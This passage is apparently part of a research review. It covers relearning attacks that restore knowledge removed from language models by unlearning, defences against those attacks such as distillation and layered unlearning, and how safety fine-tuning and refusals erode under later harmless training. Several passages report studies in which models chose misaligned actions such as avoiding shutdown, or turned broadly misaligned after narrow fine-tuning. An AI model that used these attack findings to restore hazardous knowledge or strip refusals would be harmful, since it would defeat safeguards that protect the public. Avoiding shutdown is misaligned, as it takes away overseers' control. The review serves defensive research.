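Repetition alone can make a large difference. Hu and colleagues made a Llama 2 model memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They then unlearned the lists and trained the model on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model went on to produce the full pair:

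| Length of attack | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Long | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The attack never included "Mark", so the model must have kept the association between the names. The more often it had seen them together, the more easily one brought back the other. The unlearning data contained the repeated pairs too, so the frequent pairs also had more copies to unlearn. If anything, this should have helped remove them, but they still came back most easily. As with Krishnan and colleagues' biographies, the amount of training on a fact clearly matters, but more repetition doesn't necessarily mean richer training.

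### Why recovering some facts brings back others

A small example shows how retraining on some facts could restore the rest. Suppose a model has learned ten facts and gives the answer to fact i with strength a · bᵢ. All ten facts share the weight a, only fact i uses the weight bᵢ, and every weight starts at 1. If gradient flow reduces all ten answer strengths to zero, a falls to 0 because all ten facts push it down, while each bᵢ falls only to about 0.95.

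An attacker then retrains the model on eight of the facts until their answers have a strength of 1 again. This raises the shared weight a to about 0.99, so the two facts the attacker never used return to about 0.94. If the owner had instead set each bᵢ to zero and left a unchanged, those two facts would have stayed at zero throughout the attack.

Recent explanations of relearning differ on what is shared. Some researchers say it is common directions in the model's internal activity, others say it is the wording of the questions and answers, and others say it is a mechanism that unlearning adds to the model.

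### Changes along common directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, divided the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The first few accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activity along these dominant components, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor components were smaller and more lasting.

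They explain this with a calculation that treats both the unlearning and the attack as lazy. If the activity along component k has variance σₖ², the share of the change that an attack of T steps reverses is roughly

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attack has reversed 95% of the change along the larger one, it has reversed only about 3% along the smaller one. By this formula, minor components delay recovery without preventing it, since an attack 100 times as long would reverse the smaller change too. Xiao and colleagues give a separate argument that the attack's gradients along minor components tend to cancel out, which would make full recovery difficult however long it lasted.

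Their defence, minor component unlearning, ignores the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with an existing method called CIR, which removes dominant components from each weight update. The base method trains the outputs of certain layers to become perpendicular to their original values. They then used Deeb and Roger's form of attack, with these results on the held-out questions:

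| Removal method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Base method, after attack | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With minor component unlearning, after attack | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR, after attack | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With both, after attack | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and minor component unlearning helped only a little without it. Together they brought accuracy after the attack close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

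Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after the attack, which makes the new method look better than it is. On the cybersecurity questions, adding it to CIR reduced the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of this reduction came from accuracy before the attack rising from 20.2% to 25.9%.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the choice of directions matters. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen directions instead of the dominant ones gave a cybersecurity accuracy of 37.6% after the attack, no better than with CIR alone. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On biology, ignoring only two directions raised accuracy after the attack to 36.7%, worse than leaving the method out.

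Most removal methods alter a few directions that many examples share, so retraining on any of those examples reverses the alteration for all of them. The removal is compact in this sense, whereas the original conjecture concerns whether the knowledge is compact. An effective removal may have to be more spread out than the change that first suppresses the behaviour.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses SAM, an optimiser that seeks flat minima, during unlearning. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, SAM sometimes slightly reduced recovery of the removed knowledge, but the benefits were inconsistent and often came with some loss of general ability.

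### Shared wording

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the attack data matters more than its subject. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tested whether it could still name them from their birthplaces and dates of birth. One attack used other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another used questions in the test's format about different authors.

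The differently worded questions restored fewer of the forgotten names, even though they often contained them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the differently worded questions recovered no names, while training on the questions about different authors quickly restored some. The model couldn't have learned the names from the questions about different authors, because the names were invented. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest, but the attack with matching wording restored all of them.

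Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases around a fact. For example, an answer might begin "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the stock phrase than on the name. The model can't give the name until it relearns how to begin the sentence. The phrase corresponds to the shared weight a, and each name depends on its own bᵢ.

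This also makes sense of a puzzling result from Hu and colleagues. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the forgotten pair every time, whereas Japanese text with the same ending did so only 9% of the time, no better than gibberish. Lists of women's names, which resembled the original lists but contained neither target name, restored it 20% of the time. So mentioning the right name was not enough, and a familiar form helped even without it. The name and form together worked far better than form alone, so subject matter still has some effect.

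The similarity measure is crude because it counts how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another. Yoon and colleagues also use it to explain why meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text on related subjects did. The filler scored 0.182, compared with 0.177 and 0.189 for the related texts. We can infer little about the cause from scores this close. The unlearning may have been so shallow that almost any training would reverse it.

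As a remedy, they reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. Recovery stopped after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its knowledge about other authors. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones on retained questions was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording. But the attack still used the original question format, which now matched the forget set much less closely. An attack with equally varied wording would be a fairer test.

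Wu and colleagues found that learning a fact from several paraphrases made it harder to remove selectively. This fits with the result from Yoon and colleagues, who varied the wording during removal. If a model knows a fact in many forms, removal may need to cover those forms too.

### Inhibitors and layers

Unlearning could also leave the original knowledge in place and add something that blocks it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports evidence of this in Llama 3.2 3B. Unlearning usually strengthened the influences against the forgotten answers much more than it changed the influences supporting them. Accuracy on the forget set was 0% after unlearning, but training on 10% or 30% of those facts restored a substantial share of the others.

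Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, call such a blocking mechanism an inhibitor. If one inhibitor blocks all the forgotten facts, retraining on some of them may remove it and release the rest. Their method tries to create several inhibitors by dividing the facts into groups and unlearning them in stages:

1. Unlearn group A while training the model to keep B and C.
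2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage has to separate A from B and C, so it should produce an inhibitor that applies only to A. Retraining on C may then remove the inhibitor that blocks all three groups, but the one specific to A should remain.

They tested this with two groups of points in a small classifier, and with three groups of questions about hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, using RMU as the underlying method. The table shows accuracy on a group that the attack didn't include:

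| Model | Group in the attack | Group tested | Unlearned together | Unlearned in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | B | A | 93% | 30% |
| Small classifier | A | B | 93% | 96% |
| Zephyr-7B | C | A | 43% | 26% |
| Zephyr-7B | A | C | 45% | 50% |

The protection works in only one direction, and this matters because an owner usually can't choose which examples an attacker has. An attacker with examples from the last group can't recover much of the first, but one with examples from the first group recovers at least as much of the last as before. The protection was also weaker when the attack used ordinary text instead of questions. Training on text from group C restored accuracy on group A to 36% in the layered model and 50% in the other. Adding more groups makes the method harder to tune because the model has to distinguish every pair.

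Qian and colleagues inferred the inhibitors from these patterns without isolating them inside Zephyr-7B. The patterns in the classifier have a simpler explanation, close to Xiao and colleagues' account, that doesn't require a separate blocking mechanism. Unlearning A while keeping B forces the classifier to change along directions that separate the two groups, whereas unlearning both together mostly changes what they share.

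The classifier uses fixed features and is linear in its weights, so its training is completely lazy. Relearning still spread from one group to the other, and changing only the order of unlearning reduced recovery of group A from 93% to 30%. Fragile removal therefore doesn't require rich learning. But the experiment had no comparison classifier that had never learned group A. Some of the points were close together, so learning one group could improve accuracy on the other even without earlier training on it.

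These defences could also pass Deeb and Roger's test without removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack might miss facts that are hidden separately in a model, because recovering one would not help recover another. Layered unlearning is explicitly designed to hide facts more separately, and unlearning along minor components may have a similar effect. Resistance to this attack is useful in itself, but showing that the facts are gone would require comparing the model's relearning speed with the learning speed of a model that was never trained on them.

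### Models that never learned the material

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. They trained a third model in the same way, but started it from random weights.

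When they trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the others. The model that had started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in models that had learned addition and subtraction, with multiplication and division as the skills to be removed. A model that matches a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly may therefore still have the underlying ability, as the two-layer calculation of relearning speed suggested.

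An owner who needs to remove something doesn't normally have a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues next tried distillation, training new models on the outputs of models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The new models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained without the material. Distillation worked less well when the original unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left accuracy at 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the model's answers uncertain. The model distilled after RMU also relearned faster than the one distilled after the other method.

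Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. If θ is its weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the noise. A larger α gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. Someone had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

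This resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' method of adding noise to the network and then repairing it on retained data, which suggests that the same idea works in both classifiers and language models. The damage can affect the whole network instead of targeting the unwanted knowledge, provided the repair restores only what the owner wants to keep.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead recommends filtering the pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. Filtering leaves no remnants of the material it catches, but a model can still learn that material later, as Shilov and colleagues' filtered models eventually did with biology.

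### Training or removal method

These experiments differ in what they hold constant:

| Experiment | Held constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues, image classifiers | Original training | Removal method |
| Xiao and colleagues, minor components | Original model | Removal method |
| Qian and colleagues, small classifier | Original training, fully lazy | Order of removal |
| Lee and colleagues, imitation | Outputs after removal | Weights that imitation started from |
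| Deeb and Roger, birthdays and older facts | Removal methods | Stage at which the model learned the facts |
| Hu and colleagues, pairs of names | Removal method | Repetition in the original training |

The evidence that the removal method predicts whether knowledge returns is stronger than the evidence that the original training does. In both image classifiers and language models, changing the removal method reduced recovery from almost complete to very little. The original training was the same in these comparisons, so it can't explain the difference. If the owner distils the unlearned model into one that starts from random weights, the original training can affect the new model only through the outputs it copies.

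But the last two rows show that the original training can matter a lot too. With the same removal method, recovery ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on when the model learned the facts or how often it saw them. Neither experiment establishes that the training regime caused the difference. The removal method may look more important partly because researchers have varied it far more often than the original training.

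Researchers could vary the training regime directly in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, because retraining them takes little compute. They could train the classifiers at several levels of richness, check that all had memorised the same unusual images, and apply both SCRUB and the noise method at every level. Each network would need a retrained baseline of the same richness, since a lazier network may classify fewer unusual images correctly without having seen them. If recovery after SCRUB changed with richness but recovery after the noise method didn't, the original regime would matter mainly when the removal was shallow.

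## How durable safety fine-tuning is

Developers want the behaviour taught by safety fine-tuning to last, but later training can remove it, even when the new data are harmless. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that several language models became steadily more harmful as they trained on ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. Mixing in safety examples at a ratio of 0.1 substantially reduced this increase in harmfulness.

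If storing a behaviour compactly makes it easy to remove, compact storage is a weakness in safety fine-tuning. Researchers have repeatedly found that refusals of harmful requests depend on a small number of directions or weights, so changing a small part of a model can weaken many refusals at once.

### A thin layer over existing abilities

A common explanation is that safety fine-tuning makes only a small change to a model and leaves the abilities it gained in pretraining in place. Jain and colleagues found support for this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They taught small transformers artificial tasks, such as counting letters, and then fine-tuned them to behave differently. The original ability usually survived beneath a minimal change that they called a "wrapper". Further fine-tuning on a related task brought the ability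 back within a few steps.

In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues examined a version of GPT-2 that had become less toxic through preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. Their paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, reports that the model still had the components that promote toxic text but had learned to bypass them, and that a small change made it toxic again.

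*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found similar persistence when it compared models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Problematic groups of words from pretraining remained in the final weight matrix, which turns the model's internal activity into scores for possible next words.

Ji and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses so much more data than fine-tuning. When they trained aligned models on data that opposed the alignment, the models lost it quickly at first, then changed more slowly once they were near their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

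Not all further training causes such reversion. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text about AI, then gave them all the same post-training. They measured how often each model chose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, over an aligned one. After training on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, all four models chose misaligned actions about as often as they had just after post-training. This may be because the further training data, unlike Ji and colleagues', didn't train the models against their alignment.

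The wrapper account explains why harmful abilities remain available, but it doesn't explain why later training on mathematics would disturb the wrapper. Even a thin wrapper could last indefinitely if later training didn't change it. A thin wrapper also doesn't have to come from lazy training, because a network could learn one new feature that switches an old ability off. The evidence on whether ordinary fine-tuning is close to lazy is mixed.

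### How harmless training can reach sensitive weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to safe responses. If the weights move a short distance Δθ from the safety-trained model, the loss of safety is about

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The Fisher information matrix, F, describes how strongly changing the weights in each direction affects the safe responses. If only a few directions have large values, most changes should do little harm. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, only about a millionth of a random change's squared length lies along those directions.

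But fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, and its direction changes along the way. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, the second term may not.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which start at zero, and safety depends only on y. The new task has two examples. The model outputs x + y for the first and 2x − y for the second, and the target for both is 1. At first the two examples pull y in opposite directions with equal force, so only x moves. But raising x corrects the second example twice as fast as the first, so the pulls soon become unequal and y starts to grow. It grows as about 1.5t² at first, where t is training time, and ends at 1/3.

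Since the loss of safety depends on y², it initially grows as the fourth power of training time. Doubling a short training run would make this loss about 16 times larger, compared with four times if y had moved at a steady rate from the start. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training. The proof assumes that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, that the first steps almost completely avoid those directions, and that curvature then bends the path towards them.

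The two-weight model is linear in its weights, so the lazy picture describes it exactly, yet y still moves. This shows that the first gradient isn't enough to judge safety, even in a lazy model. Safety is secure in a lazy model if every example's gradient avoids the sensitive directions, because no combination of those gradients can then change y. In the rich regime the gradients themselves change during training, so checking each one at the start doesn't guarantee safety.

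Some defences block movement along a fixed set of sensitive directions. Blocking y would work in the two-weight model, but in a real network the sensitive directions can also rotate during training.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, either by training all the weights or only LoRA's small added matrices. Another language model then rated their responses to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

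| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning did not always increase harmfulness, contrary to the paper's claim. Llama's harmfulness score didn't rise when it was fine-tuned with LoRA on summaries or mathematics, but training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63. The damage therefore depends heavily on the model as well as the data.

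The experiments support only part of the theory. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. When all the weights were trained, the total weight change usually lay further along those directions for damaging datasets than for harmless ones. This measure didn't work for LoRA. It also shows only where the weights ended up, which does not establish that curvature moved them there. Springer and colleagues did not calculate the curvature term, which takes a great deal of computation for a language model, so whether it causes safety to decline in practice remains untested.

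### Answering harmless requests that a model used to refuse

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Training a model to answer such requests may also teach it to refuse less in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Offset Learning* with harmless requests that a model initially tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers.

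The loss of refusals spread to harmful requests only when the model initially refused many of the training requests and had no superficial rule that would let it answer them while keeping its other refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, two training sets initially provoked refusals at nearly the same rate, 94% and 91%, but only the first allowed such a rule. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful test requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. This gap is very large, though Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a response without a refusal isn't necessarily useful to someone who wants to do harm.

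One training set that a superficial rule could satisfy made a smaller Llama model stop refusing many requests early in training, but most of those refusals returned as training continued. Perhaps the model first became less likely to refuse in general and only later learned the narrower rule.

These results resemble the earlier example of ten facts that share a weight, in which retraining on eight facts restored the other two. If refusals on many subjects depend on a shared tendency, weakening it for harmless requests weakens it for harmful ones too. The experiments don't show where that tendency is in the model, but they suggest that checking the training data for harmful content isn't enough to predict the damage to refusals.

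### Safety that lasted in agents

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected helpfulness training to undo safety training but found that most of the safety training survived. The experiments used four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, as agents that complete multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but carried some risk. One was to increase the dose of a patient's medication, with no amount given. A safe agent would find out the correct dose, but one of the models guessed it.

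The models scored poorly on safety to begin with, so Plaut gave them preference training for safety and then for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived is

(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe and S_help are the safety scores after only one kind of training, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, if the three scores were 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34, respectively, 84% of the gain would have survived. That was the average at both training strengths tested, with results for individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. In the reverse order, only 11% or 4% of the helpfulness gain survived, depending on the training strength.

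The second stage didn't increase helpfulness much either, so the helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. Each stage penalised departures from the model it started with, but the same penalty allowed large changes during safety training, so it can't fully explain why the second stage had so little effect.

Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks. Asking for a missing dose can help complete a request, whereas refusing a request conflicts directly with answering it. But across all the training runs, gains in safety accompanied losses in helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with much overlap. Although all the training used LoRA and all the tasks came from one benchmark, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that any later training soon removes safety behaviour.

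### Safety data in pretraining

If safety fine-tuning is fragile because it comes late in training, teaching safety during pretraining might make it last longer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) summarises recent studies as showing that models with safety data in pretraining keep their safety substantially better during later fine-tuning. The results of the individual experiments are more mixed than this summary suggests.

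*Safety Pretraining* (2025) tests models with 1.7 billion parameters. In the main comparison, safety fine-tuning brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero whether or not pretraining had included safety data. Training on school mathematics then revealed a difference. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Success rate of harmful requests |
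|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| As above, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| As above, plus lessons about why some behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |

Filtering out harmful text made the refusals slightly less durable, perhaps because the model was trained on fewer examples of what it was supposed to refuse. Filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model without teaching it to refuse, so this result is compatible with the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards.

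The paper also compares introducing a special tag for unsafe text during pretraining with introducing it only in later fine-tuning. After mathematics training, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time with the first approach and 30% with the second. The model sees far more tagged text in pretraining, however, so the two approaches differ in the amount of tagged data as well as the timing.

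Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more systematically. Using similar safety data and model sizes, they introduced the data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. They trained a fourth model only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, refusals held up best after mathematics training when the safety data was introduced after 20% of pretraining. Introducing it at the start worked best with a modified generation method that discards possible continuations the model is likely to tag as unsafe.

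Models that started training on safety data earlier also saw more of it, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. But the model that started after 20% of pretraining saw less than the one that started immediately, so quantity alone can't explain its greater durability. They repeated their safety tests by generating new text from the same models, not by pretraining new ones, so the small differences between start times could partly reflect chance differences between models.

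They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish safe from harmful text using the models' internal activity. The earliest start made the two easiest to separate, but it didn't produce the most durable refusals under ordinary generation. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text is therefore not enough for durable safety.

### The same data early and late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, provide the best control for the amount of data. They added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens. One 3-billion-parameter model learned from the reflections throughout pretraining. Another learned from the same reflections only during midtraining, the final stage of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls. Both had the same post-training, and their training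 losses covered the same tokens.

The early model followed the written principles behind the reflections better than the late model did, and it made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Its advantage in the dilemmas was about 19 percentage points, compared with 4 points in a pair of smaller models with less pretraining. The late model resisted attempts to make it comply with harmful requests at least as well as the early model. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure may have strengthened its refusals, which fits the finding that models are usually slowest to unlearn the refusals they learned last.

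All the models were then trained on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores on both values tests fell, and the early model kept its lead. Keeping the lead doesn't show that its values were more durable. If two models scored 80 and 60 and each lost 15 points, the first would still be ahead even though its values had been no harder to erode.

Resistance to harmful requests is easier to compare because all the models started at about the same level. On one set of direct requests, later training on chemistry data raised the share that succeeded from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. For refusals, the content of the later training mattered more than when the model first learned its values.

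This seems to conflict with the results of *Safety Pretraining*, where pretraining did make refusals more durable. The difference may be due to the pretraining content, since the models in *Safety Pretraining* practised refusals, whereas Minder and colleagues' models learned to comment on documents. Their models also lost much of their advantage in the moral dilemmas when post-training used answers in a different style from the value training.

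Tice and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from starting early. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the share of misaligned choices, measured before post-training, from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the share was 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% for one trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining. The second model trained on about a tenth as many of the documents. Many of the documents described situations like those in the test, which may be why adding them late was enough.

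In a harsher test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four started giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and no type of pretraining consistently reduced the effect.

### What timing shows about the training regime

None of the pretraining studies measured how lazy or rich the training was. Early training may be richer because the model is still forming many of its features, but timing is a poor proxy for richness. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the late model learned the reflections at a falling learning rate, which should make training lazier. It was also trained on them in a more concentrated form, started with features it had already formed, and had less training afterwards. Any of these differences could explain why its values generalised less well, even though the data were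 the same.

The results also don't fit the idea that richer learning always makes safety more durable. If it did, the earliest start in Sam and colleagues' experiment should have been the most robust, but a somewhat later one did better under ordinary generation. Early training gave Minder and colleagues' models different values but didn't make their refusals last longer. Minder and colleagues have released pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers could measure how much the neural tangent kernel changed while each model learned the reflections.

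Durability can also vary widely when the training settings stay the same. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained models with 135 million parameters on an invented world of drugs and their effects. The models could say what a drug does but had to refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. All the models used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and they differed in their data. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded as follows:

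| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests removed | 43.2% | Not much affected |
| Answers to harmful requests rewritten as warnings | 62.0% | Not much affected |
| All mention of harmful effects removed | Close to 0% | 53.9% |
| Answers to harmful requests removed, safety judgements added | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first model had never seen an answer to a harmful request, but it could work one out by reversing what it knew about side effects. Removing all mention of harmful effects prevented this but also removed much useful knowledge. The last model knew about the side effects, but pretraining and later fine-tuning had taught it to judge the safety of text at regular intervals. Li and colleagues didn't check whether the different data also changed the training regime, so a difference in durability between two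 models can't be attributed to how richly they learned.
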